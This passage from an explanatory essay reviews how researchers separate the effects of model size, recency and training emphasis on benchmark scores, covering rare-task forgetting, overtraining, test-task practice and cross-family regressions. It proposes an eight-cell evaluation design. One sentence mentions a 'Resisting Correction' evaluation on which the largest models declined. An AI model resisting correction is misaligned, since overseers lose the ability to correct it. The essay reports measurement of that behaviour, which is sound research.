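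If Marín's models had to give a letter and nearly always chose A, and A was correct for 20% of the 250 questions, every model would score about 20% regardless of size. Loss could still fall as the models got larger. At a loss of 3.1, a model typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 4.5%, and at 2.1, about 12%. A model with no mathematical ability that divided its probability equally among the four letters would give the correct one 25%, for a loss of only 1.39. So the larger models may have learned only that a letter should come next. Counting how often each model chose each letter would test this explanation.

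The paper's figures also conflict with each other. For a second experiment, it lists starting MMLU scores of 50.0% for the OPT model with 2.7 billion parameters and 43.8% for the one with 6.7 billion, more than double their scores in the main test. Those percentages match 8 and 7 correct answers out of 16, so the second experiment may have been too small to be very informative.

### How frequent examples overwrite rare ones

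A controlled experiment can also vary how often a task appears in the training text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues trained models with nominal sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into ordinary text, at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Each example was three tokens long. In the comparison task, 100 random words had secret ranks, and the third word showed whether the first ranked below the second. "Address analyze pony", for example, meant that "address" ranked below "analyze", because "pony" stood for "true". The other task was to add secret numbers and keep only the last two digits of the sum. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model could do well only by learning the rule.

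Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. With one comparison example per batch of about 4 million tokens, the smaller models stopped improving at the task one after another, while the larger ones improved further. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of any size that predicted ordinary text equally well were also about equally good at the task, though larger models needed less text to reach the same level.

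This is direct evidence that including more examples of a task in training can compensate for a model's smaller size. A small model that fails to learn a task from one example per batch may learn it from ten. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples might teach a task more efficiently than making the model larger, but they did not measure how many extra examples would replace a given number of parameters.

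They explain the small models' failure as a cycle of learning and forgetting. A rare example shifts the weights slightly towards solving its task, and then frequent examples pull them back. In their simplest mathematical model, two tasks compete for a single artificial neuron. After G updates from the common task, the fraction of the rare task's progress that remains is about

(1 − 2η)^G

where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, about 82% remains after 10 updates and 13% after 100. A large model has room to learn the common tasks well. Once it has, they cause only weak updates, and more of what it learned from the rare example survives until the next one.

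Two further experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers kept the total number of rare examples fixed but varied their spacing, from one in every batch to 100 in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to worse results, as expected if the model forgets the rare task during the gaps. In the second, they measured whether training on ordinary text pushed the relevant neurons along the direction that mattered for the rare task, with 0 meaning no overlap. The overlap averaged 0.10 for the 20-million-parameter model and less than 0.0001 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

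Extra examples of one task can have a cost elsewhere. In a simplified version of the problem, the researchers proved that a model with room for N features keeps the N with the highest priority, which is how often a task appears multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has features worth 1, 0.5 and 0.25, while a rare task makes up 10% and has one feature worth 1:

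| Share of data, common / rare | Priorities of the common task's features | Priority of the rare task's feature | What a model with room for three learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 | 0.1 | All of the common task, none of the rare one |
| 70% / 30% | 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 | 0.3 | The rare task and two features of the common one |

A model with room for four features learns everything in both cases. The smaller model can match it on the rare task if the data changes, but then does worse on the common one. A small product that beats a larger one on a single task may likewise have improved on that task while getting worse at others.

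In the language-model experiment, Huang and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for every model. This could exaggerate the effect of size, because a rate that suits a model with 4 billion parameters may be too low for one with 4 million. Magnusson and colleagues adjusted both learning rate and batch size to each model's size.

### Recency as a bundle of causes

Newer models perform differently from older ones only because of what developers change between versions, such as the data, the amount of training, the settings or the post-training. Researchers can vary these factors one at a time.

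The order in which models learn simple tasks can change little between generations, depending on how researchers measure learning. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models from four families, including Pythia and the much newer OLMo-3. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The similarity disappeared when the researchers instead measured each model against its own best score.

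Magnusson and colleagues measured the effect of data by training models on 25 collections of text, or recipes, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 1,050 models. A developer choosing between two recipes for a 1-billion-parameter model could train a 150-million-parameter model on each and pick the recipe that did better. This gave the right answer for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs.

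Some of those errors may occur because the better recipe really does change as size increases. If so, a developer who changes recipes between versions could improve its small model but make its large one worse. Other errors are probably due to random variation between training runs. For some recipes, scores at 1 billion parameters varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so the gap between two single runs could have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Magnusson and colleagues say it is difficult to tell the two explanations apart. Small models were a good guide to larger ones on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but almost useless on BoolQ.

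More training text usually helps, but it can make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoints were the same size and had been pretrained on the same kind of data, but on different amounts of it. Before instruction training, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, and only about as good as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

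The public checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was still falling, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on budgets from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The same amount of random noise in the weights did more damage to models that had trained longer. For the 30-million-parameter model, they also chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint. Even with that rate, very long pretraining made the model worse at predicting general text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. On two, it also made the model worse at the new task.

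They found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because those models were trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the problem in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. Qwen3-8B was trained on 4,500. But a fixed ratio is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in *EvoLM* a 1-billion-parameter model's post-trained scores on some tasks outside mathematics began to fall after only 160 tokens per parameter.

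*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in learning rate and weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. The best version after pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. At each learning rate, stronger weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning. Developers seldom announce a change in weight decay, so to an outsider its effect would look like an effect of the model's age.

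### From small suites to current products

The main suites are small compared with the models people use:

| Study | Parameters | What varied | Training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, with repeats by van der Wal and colleagues | 14 million to 12 billion; repeats up to 410 million | Size, amount of text, seed | Pretraining |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 4 million to 1 billion | Size, data, seed | Pretraining |
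| Huang and colleagues | 4 million to 4 billion | Size, frequency and spacing of a task | Pretraining |
| Springer and colleagues, new models | 15 million to 90 million | Size, amount of text | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.5 billion to 4 billion | Size, amount of training at each stage | Pretraining to reinforcement learning |

The main obstacle to running these experiments on large models is the computation they require. Magnusson and colleagues' pretraining experiments took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, although their largest models had only 1 billion parameters. By the usual approximation, pretraining Qwen3-32B once takes about 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining one of those 1-billion-parameter models. Repeating the training with several seeds and data recipes would multiply that further.

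Most of the suites also omit the later training stages that turn a text predictor into a product. Only Qi and colleagues trained their models with reinforcement learning, and they used far less of it than developers of current reasoning models do. Developers also often distill small commercial models from larger ones, and these comparisons of size do not reproduce that process.

Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, which can lack a problem seen in small models or show one that small models lack. Overtraining harmed OLMo-1B but not the 7-billion-parameter models at the same number of tokens. On Resisting Correction, the late decline appeared only in the largest model of each suite (12 billion parameters in Pythia and 52 billion in Anthropic's), so testing models only up to 4 billion parameters would not have revealed it.

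## Statistical comparisons across many model families

Developers have released hundreds of open-weight models, many far larger than any in a controlled suite. Outsiders can't retrain these models with one factor changed, but they can collect scores for many models and use regression to estimate how accuracy varies with size, date or training data when the other recorded factors are equal. Regression can't adjust for the many differences that developers leave unrecorded.

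### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used this approach to find out why newer models score higher than older ones. They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K. For each test they fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

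C is the compute used in training, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The term r is the score from pure guessing, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

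Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 because around then developers began to describe in their reports how they prepared models for tests. For example, Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining text of its Qwen models, and Meta used benchmark scores to choose Llama 3's data mix. The researchers call this training on the test task and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data.

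Nobody outside the developers knows how much of this training each model has had. The researchers therefore gave every model the same additional training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead then shrank to about half a point on each test, which is not significantly different from zero.

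After fine-tuning, models with more training compute still scored higher, and the formula fitted the new scores even better than the old ones.

Models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in size. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion, used about the same amount of computation (roughly 7 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 operations) and had similar scores. The regression treats them as equal in scale, although Llama 2 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters. It can estimate the effect of recency at a given compute but cannot separate the effect of size from that of training text.

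### Recreating the gap in older models

If practice explains the newer models' lead, older models given practice should gain a similar lead over older models without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same material and compared them with the originals. The table gives each gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
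| Newer and older models, after fine-tuning all of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after fine-tuning all of them | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The artificial gap was slightly larger than the real one, which is expected if only some of the newer models had practised. This part of the study is an experiment because the two groups started as the same models. It shows that practice can produce a gap of this size, but it does not show that practice caused the real gap.

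The newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which test science and common sense, are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the questions so that models had to pick a letter from A to D, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Scoring MMLU by the probabilities of full answers cut their lead to less than a point. Most of their advantage on MMLU therefore came from being better at lettered multiple-choice questions, not from knowing more. This fits Li's finding that newer open-weight models of a given size were no better at recalling facts.

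The same result casts more doubt on Marín's claim that OPT and Pythia had reached a ceiling in mathematics. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored about as well as chance on MMLU, so making them larger seemed useless. After fine-tuning, the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families improved with compute in much the same way. Among all the older models, accuracy began to rise above chance at about the compute of Pythia 6.9B before fine-tuning, and at about the compute of Pythia 410M after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples.

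### What a causal reading assumes

To argue that practice caused the newer models' lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out a causal diagram. In it, a model's date affects its compute and its amount of practice, compute can also affect practice, and all three affect accuracy. Fine-tuning then acts as an intervention that sets practice to the same level for every model. This reading depends on several assumptions:

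- Practice eventually stops helping, and the fine-tuning was enough to bring every model to that point.
- Practice after pretraining has about the same effect as similar material mixed into pretraining.
- The formulas describe the relationships well, and the diagram leaves out no common cause that would distort them.

Some evidence supports the first two assumptions. Older models caught up, which they couldn't have done if they had needed much more practice. The researchers also trained a program to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and scores. Its accuracy was 65% with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores, but only 52 to 53% after the older models were fine-tuned. The third assumption is harder to check.

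Under these assumptions, practice accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K. Everything else that changed with date accounts for an estimated −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is imprecise enough that the study might not have detected a further advantage of about 6 points for newer models.

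The newer models' lead was still real, because anyone who used the models as released would have got much better answers to mathematics problems from a newer one. Training on 600,000 worked problems probably also teaches some mathematics, not just a format. But the study shows that most of the apparent effect of recency came from an emphasis in training that an owner of an older model could add through further training.

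On five harder tests, the same fine-tuning explained less. The table again gives newer models' lead in percentage points.

| Test | As released | After fine-tuning | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

The practice questions may have been a poor match for some of these tests. MMLU Pro offers ten answers to each question, while most of the practice questions offered four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four answers per question, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. But newer models may also have made real progress on MMLU Pro and MATH.

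The newest of the 56 models, Qwen2, dates from June 2024. The results therefore predate today's reasoning models, and they are poor evidence that a few hundred thousand examples could make a 2023 model perform as well as a reasoning model.

### The same practice for every benchmark

A follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They tried three learning rates each time and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

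They then measured how far the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that come in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share that come in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on about 24% of model pairs before fine-tuning gave the models equal practice, and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

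When one model beats another on one benchmark and loses to it on the next, unequal preparation is a likely reason, since about half of these conflicts disappeared once every model had been fine-tuned for the task. The method may look somewhat better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Their rankings also describe how good a model can become at a task, which is more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune it than to someone who will use it as released.

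The newest models in this study are Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and nobody appears to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026. Some evidence suggests that rankings of newer models still depend heavily on the benchmark. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) compared seven open-weight models, including two from the Qwen3.5 family and gpt-oss-20B, on tests in more than 60 languages. On reasoning tests, 46% of the variation in scores came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, more than came from some models being better overall. They did not fine-tune the models first, so it is unclear whether unequal practice is the cause.

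### Predicting scores from data and architecture

Training emphasis includes more than practice, and Liu and colleagues looked at a wider range of design choices in their catalogue of 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's architecture and the proportions of web text, code, books and other material in its training data. Where a developer had not published the data, they generated text from the model with an empty prompt and classified the output.

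They used these features to train a program made of many small decision trees, each of which sorts models by questions such as whether code made up more than a fifth of the training data. They then used the program to predict the scores of models it had not been trained on, and compared its errors with those of a version given only parameter count and number of training tokens. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The first column shows the error from guessing the median score every time.

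| Test | Median score | Size and tokens | All features | Improvement from extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

The smallest improvement was 3%, on the mathematics test MathQA. Even on GSM8K, knowing size and tokens reduced the error by nearly 10 points, and the extra features reduced it by only one more. Scale therefore accounted for most of the reduction in error, but the extra features partly explained why two models of the same scale could still differ. Liu and colleagues chose the features by how much each reduced the prediction error, so some of the improvement might not carry over to new models.

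The share of code in the training data was among the most useful features for predicting performance. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25% code did better on programming but worse on several tests of ordinary language, and 15 to 25% seemed the best compromise between the two. Models that tended to produce web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA.

These associations describe how scores differed between models trained on more or less code, but developers who chose more code also made other choices. If they also filtered their text more carefully, for instance, the program could attribute the benefit of filtering to code. It would still predict scores well as long as models with more code also had more carefully filtered text, but a developer who added code without the filtering would get less improvement than predicted.

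When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split their 56 models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, at equal compute. Someone with only that regression might conclude that training on Chinese text improves a model's scores on English tests. But after all the models were trained on the same practice material, this gap also shrank to about a point or less. The models trained on both languages had probably already received more training relevant to the tests.

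Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need experiments, and they ran a few, training 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. The results mostly agreed with the associations from the 92-model analysis. One exception was that a model trained on 50% web text had a slightly lower loss on TruthfulQA than one trained on 30%, although accuracy moved in the expected direction. The experiments are stronger evidence that the data mixture itself matters, but only for small models early in training.

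### How pooling families can reverse a slope

Parameter count can mislead in the same way as the share of code. In this invented example, two developers have each released three models, and the table gives their scores on one task:

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1 billion: 60 | 2 billion: 63 | 4 billion: 66 |
| Family B | 16 billion: 48 | 32 billion: 51 | 64 billion: 54 |

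Each doubling of size adds 3 points in both families. Yet a single straight line fitted to all six results falls by about 2.1 points per doubling, because the developer with the smaller models trained them better for the task. A researcher who pooled the families would report inverse scaling, although neither family shows it. If the developer with the larger models had trained better, pooling would instead exaggerate the benefit of size.

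Giving each family its own baseline in the regression solves this problem. The estimated effect of size is then 3 points per doubling, and family B's models score 24 points lower than family A's would at the same size, though the regression does not identify the cause of that gap.

A small model can outperform a much larger one from another family, even when size generally helps within families. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would. A model scored well if it agreed with the majority of the people surveyed and predicted that majority correctly. In a regression on 23 models from six families, with a separate baseline for each family, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a score 8.6 points higher (95% interval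 3.4 to 13.4). But Google's Flan-T5-XXL ranked above Falcon-180B, which is about 16 times its size.

The Llama 2 family is an exception to that average gain. Its smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, did better than about 33% of the people in the survey. The 13-billion model did better than almost none of them, and the 70-billion model did better than 7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that Meta did not train the three models in the same way. A regression with the same slope for every family cannot represent this pattern.

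### A separate slope for each family

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, let the effect of size vary between families. Their benchmark has over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. They wanted to know whether larger models have a smaller gap between English and other languages. For this analysis they used only questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those on mathematics or physics. Slightly simplified, their regression is:

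log-odds of a correct answer = (β0 + family baseline) + (β1 + family slope) × log(size) + β2 × original + β3 × original × log(size) + language + question

The log-odds are 0 when a model has a 50% chance of being right and rise as the chance rises. "Original" is 1 when the question is in its original language and 0 when it is in English. The last two terms account for some languages and questions being harder than others. β1 is the average effect of size across families, and each family's slope adjusts that average for the family.

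| Estimate | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size (β1) | 0.430 | 0.138 to 0.727 |
| Original language instead of English (β2) | −0.371 | −0.616 to −0.141 |
| Change in the language gap with size (β3) | 0.079 | −0.214 to 0.447 |

Larger models were more accurate, and models did worse in the original languages than in English. The interval for the effect of size on this gap includes zero, so it is unclear whether the gap is narrower for larger models. The researchers fitted the regression with an approximation that can make such intervals too narrow.

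The next table shows the total slope for each family. The last column expresses each slope as the accuracy that a model starting at 50% would reach after a tenfold increase in size. This conversion assumes natural logarithms, which fit the published scores.

| Family | Models | Slope | Accuracy after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 | 55% |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 | 66% |
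| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 | 67% |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 | 69% |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 | 72% |
| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 | 79% |

Accuracy increased with model size in all six families, but the steepest slope is about seven times the shallowest. Four of the slopes are each based on only two models. To compensate, the regression pulls each family's estimate towards the average of all six, most strongly where there is least data. Without this adjustment, an unusual result from one model could give its family an extreme slope.

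Romanou and colleagues left out a seventh family, Tiny Aya, because all four of its models have 3.35 billion parameters. Without differences in size, they could not estimate a slope.

Even a precise family slope does not measure the effect of parameter count alone. Gemma has the steepest slope, but Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on up to seven times as much text as the smallest one listed in its report. The Gemma group also includes a first-generation model with 7 billion parameters as well as newer models. Its slope therefore reflects training text and recency as well as size, and giving the family its own baseline does not remove either of those other effects.

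Individual reversals can still occur when all these slopes rise. On widely documented facts about particular places, Qwen3-14B scored 64.0% in the original languages and Qwen3-32B scored 62.7%. On the 993 questions in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, Gemma 3-4B had the best score of any model, 27.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 23.3%. But each question has four options, so both models were close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the result is a poor reason to prefer the small model for Oromo.

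### A prediction that depends on one model

Regressions become less reliable when researchers extend them beyond the model sizes they tested. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied why small AI agents repeat mistakes. When an agent's request to a tool fails, the software usually adds the failed request and the error message to the agent's transcript. Gumaan measured how much this record changed the log-probability that the model would write the same request again. Ideally, the change would be negative, since the error message should discourage repetition.

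| Model | Parameters (billions) | Increase in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 23.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 | 12.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 13.9 |

A line through all six results falls by 9.5 for each tenfold increase in size and reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. If the trend held, error messages would start to work as intended above that size. But when Gumaan refitted the line six times, leaving out a different model each time, the crossing point ranged from 20 billion to 79 billion. The published figures imply that the low estimate comes from leaving out the largest model and the high one from leaving out the smallest. Gumaan cites these numbers as a reason not to trust the prediction, which is for a model about 22 times larger than any in the study.

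The evidence here is more solid within one family than across families, where the answer can depend on the measure. The effect shrank from 23.9 to 18.6 to 13.9 across the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B is slightly larger and newer than Qwen2.5-0.5B but has a worse figure in the table. But when Gumaan calculated each model's chance of picking the failed request from four candidates, Qwen3-0.6B did better, with a 30% chance against 60% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

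### Families that differ in efficiency

A single scaling law can also cover many model families if it allows for differences in how efficiently they turn training compute into capabilities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) built such a law from about 100 public models without training any new ones. The law assumes that a few underlying capabilities explain a model's scores on many tests, and that families differ only in this efficiency. A model's score on a given task then rises with its capabilities along an S-shaped curve. The law could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests.

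This gives a useful default explanation when a small model from one developer beats a larger one from another, which is that the first developer's training was more efficient. Being small need not be an advantage in itself. But "efficiency" covers data, architecture and everything else that differs between families, so the law measures the difference without explaining it. The law also has trouble explaining inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task. If scores rise with capability, and capability rises with compute, a larger model can never do worse than a smaller one from the same family trained on the same text.

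*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its earlier checkpoints and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming any particular curve. On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to loss. It was more accurate partly because it can follow curves that level off or fall as well as those that rise. It also worked on model families that it had not been trained on. A developer could use such a network to predict that a larger model will do worse on a task, but not to find out whether parameters, data or something else will be responsible.

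### Models built on the same base

Many released models share a base model. For example, some of DeepSeek's reworked Qwen models share one with Alibaba's own. Of the 61 models in the fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues, 24 are post-trained versions of base models also in the study. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models built on only about two dozen base models. To account for these relationships, they treated each family as one group when calculating the uncertainty of their estimates.

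Grouping corrects the uncertainty but not the estimate. If one excellent 8-billion-parameter base has ten popular descendants and a mediocre 70-billion-parameter base has two, small models will look better on average, and the quality of the two bases will be confounded with size. Outsiders may not know which closed models share a base, although Li's method of comparing wrong answers can give a clue.

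A regression can remove this confounding by giving each base model its own baseline, just as it can for families. It then compares only models that started from the same weights, so their differences come mostly from post-training. Zhou and colleagues used this principle when they compared LLaMA and BLOOM models with and without instruction training. But this method usually can't measure the effect of size, because models with the same base usually have the same number of parameters. For instance, versions 1.1 and 1.3 of the chat model Vicuna 13B both come from LLaMA 13B and are the same size, so comparing them can show only the effect of a change in post-training.

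## An evaluation that would separate size, recency and training emphasis

Regression is limited to the models developers have released. In a planned evaluation, the tester chooses which models to compare, gives them equal training for the task and decides in advance which differences matter. Three recent studies each include part of this design.

### The effect to estimate

"Are smaller models better at cataloguing?" is too vague to test. An evaluation could instead measure how many percentage points the share of correct catalogue records rises or falls when model size increases from about 8 billion to about 32 billion parameters, averaged across model families. The two models in each comparison should belong to the same generation, have had the same training on cataloguing and work at the same reasoning effort.

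The effect of recency needs a specific definition, such as the change in accuracy between two named generations of models with equal size and equal training on the task. The effect of training emphasis is the change in a model's score when it is trained on the task.

### Eight cells for each family

The smallest design that can estimate all three effects uses four models from each family: a small and a large one from both an older and a newer generation. The tester scores them as released, then fine-tunes all four on the same task data and scores them again, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. This gives eight scores per family. In the invented example below, the first row shows the vendor whose new small model beat its new large one by 74 to 71.

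| | Older, small | Older, large | Newer, small | Newer, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 60 | 66 | 74 | 71 |
| After the same task training | 76 | 82 | 81 | 87 |

Different pairs of cells estimate different effects:

| Comparison | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Large minus small, as released | 66 − 60 = 6; 71 − 74 = −3 | Size mixed with unequal practice |
| Large minus small, after task training | 82 − 76 = 6; 87 − 81 = 6 | Size with equal practice |
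| Newer minus older, after task training | 81 − 76 = 5; 87 − 82 = 5 | Recency with equal practice |
| Change in the size effect between generations | 6 − 6 = 0 | Whether size matters more or less in newer models |
| Gain from task training | 16, 16, 7 and 16 | How much each model still had to learn from practice |

Three of the models gain 16 points from the training, but the new small one gains only 7 because its vendor had already trained it for this task. The reversal disappears once all four models are equally trained for the task. If larger size itself lowered scores in the new generation, the new small model would still lead after fine-tuning, perhaps by 90 to 87. The tester would then have to check other causes, such as overly long answers.

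Fine-tuning can also hide differences between models. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports that mid-sized and large models differed negligibly after fine-tuning on enough task data, regardless of developer. Size may not matter for that task, or the models may all have reached the highest score that the test's labels allow. The evaluation therefore needs a task on which even the best fine-tuned model still makes many mistakes.

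Each model also needs its own best learning rate, chosen on questions that are not in the test. Another copy of each model, fine-tuned for just as long on unrelated material, would show whether the gain comes from the task data or from fine-tuning in general.

### A main model, a smaller one and a predecessor

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared three models from each of four vendors on 16 questions that psychologists use to study human biases. They collected 100 answers to each question from each model. The models fill three of the four cells needed before fine-tuning:

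| Vendor | Older, small | Older, large ("predecessor") | Newer, small ("smaller") | Newer, large (main model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | None | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
| Google | None | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Meta | None | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |

On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.0 Pro two. On six questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles, the order reversed. Claude 3 Haiku gave mostly rational answers to three of the six and the larger Claude 3 Opus to none, because Opus more often made the choices that people typically make. Haiku therefore did better on these questions if the user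 wants a rational adviser, but not if the user wants a realistic stand-in for a human.

The labels "smaller" and "predecessor" mix several factors. OpenAI released GPT-4o more than a year after GPT-4 and has not published the size of either, so a comparison of the two may reflect recency as much as size. Bini and colleagues compare predecessors with main models "of a similar scale", but they put GPT-3.5 Turbo at 175 billion parameters and cite unofficial estimates of over a trillion for GPT-4. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a comparison of those two includes the effect of distillation.

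Meta's models come closest to a test that separates size from recency. Llama 3 8B and 70B differ in size but have similar architectures and training data. Llama 2 70B has the same number of parameters as Llama 3 70B, but the newer generation was trained on roughly eight times as much text, so comparing the two generations also includes a large change in training.

Without a small older model, nobody can tell whether size had the same effect in both generations. For Meta, Llama 2 7B could have been that model. A crossed design also needs tasks that every model can attempt. The study included two tasks with charts, which none of the four predecessors could read, so those tasks could not test recency.

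### A grid of families and sizes

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) chose open-weight models to fill a grid of families and sizes. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing details such as names and numbers. Their regression covers 35 models, 11 of which they ran both with and without reasoning. With reasoning off, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 0.95 with each doubling of model size, enough to raise a score from 50% to 72%.

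Models from two developers fill all four cells before fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 languages for the versions that answer without extended reasoning.

| | Older, 7B | Older, 32B | Newer, 7B or 8B | Newer, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 73.6 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 90.9 |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | 26.1 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 74.7 |

In both Qwen and OLMo, the larger model outscored the smaller one in each generation, and the newer model outscored the older one at each size. Between generations, the larger model's lead shrank from 15.5 points to 5.8 in Qwen and from 33.5 to 22.8 in OLMo. A score near 90% has little room to rise, which could explain some of this. But the lead also shrank in log-odds, which account for that limit, from about 1.1 to 0.6 in Qwen and from 1.4 to 1.0 in OLMo.

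Reasoning changes how a new small model compares with an old large one. Qwen3-8B trailed Qwen2.5-32B by 4 points without reasoning and matched it with reasoning. OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter instruction model trailed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by almost 8 points, while the version trained to reason led by 14.

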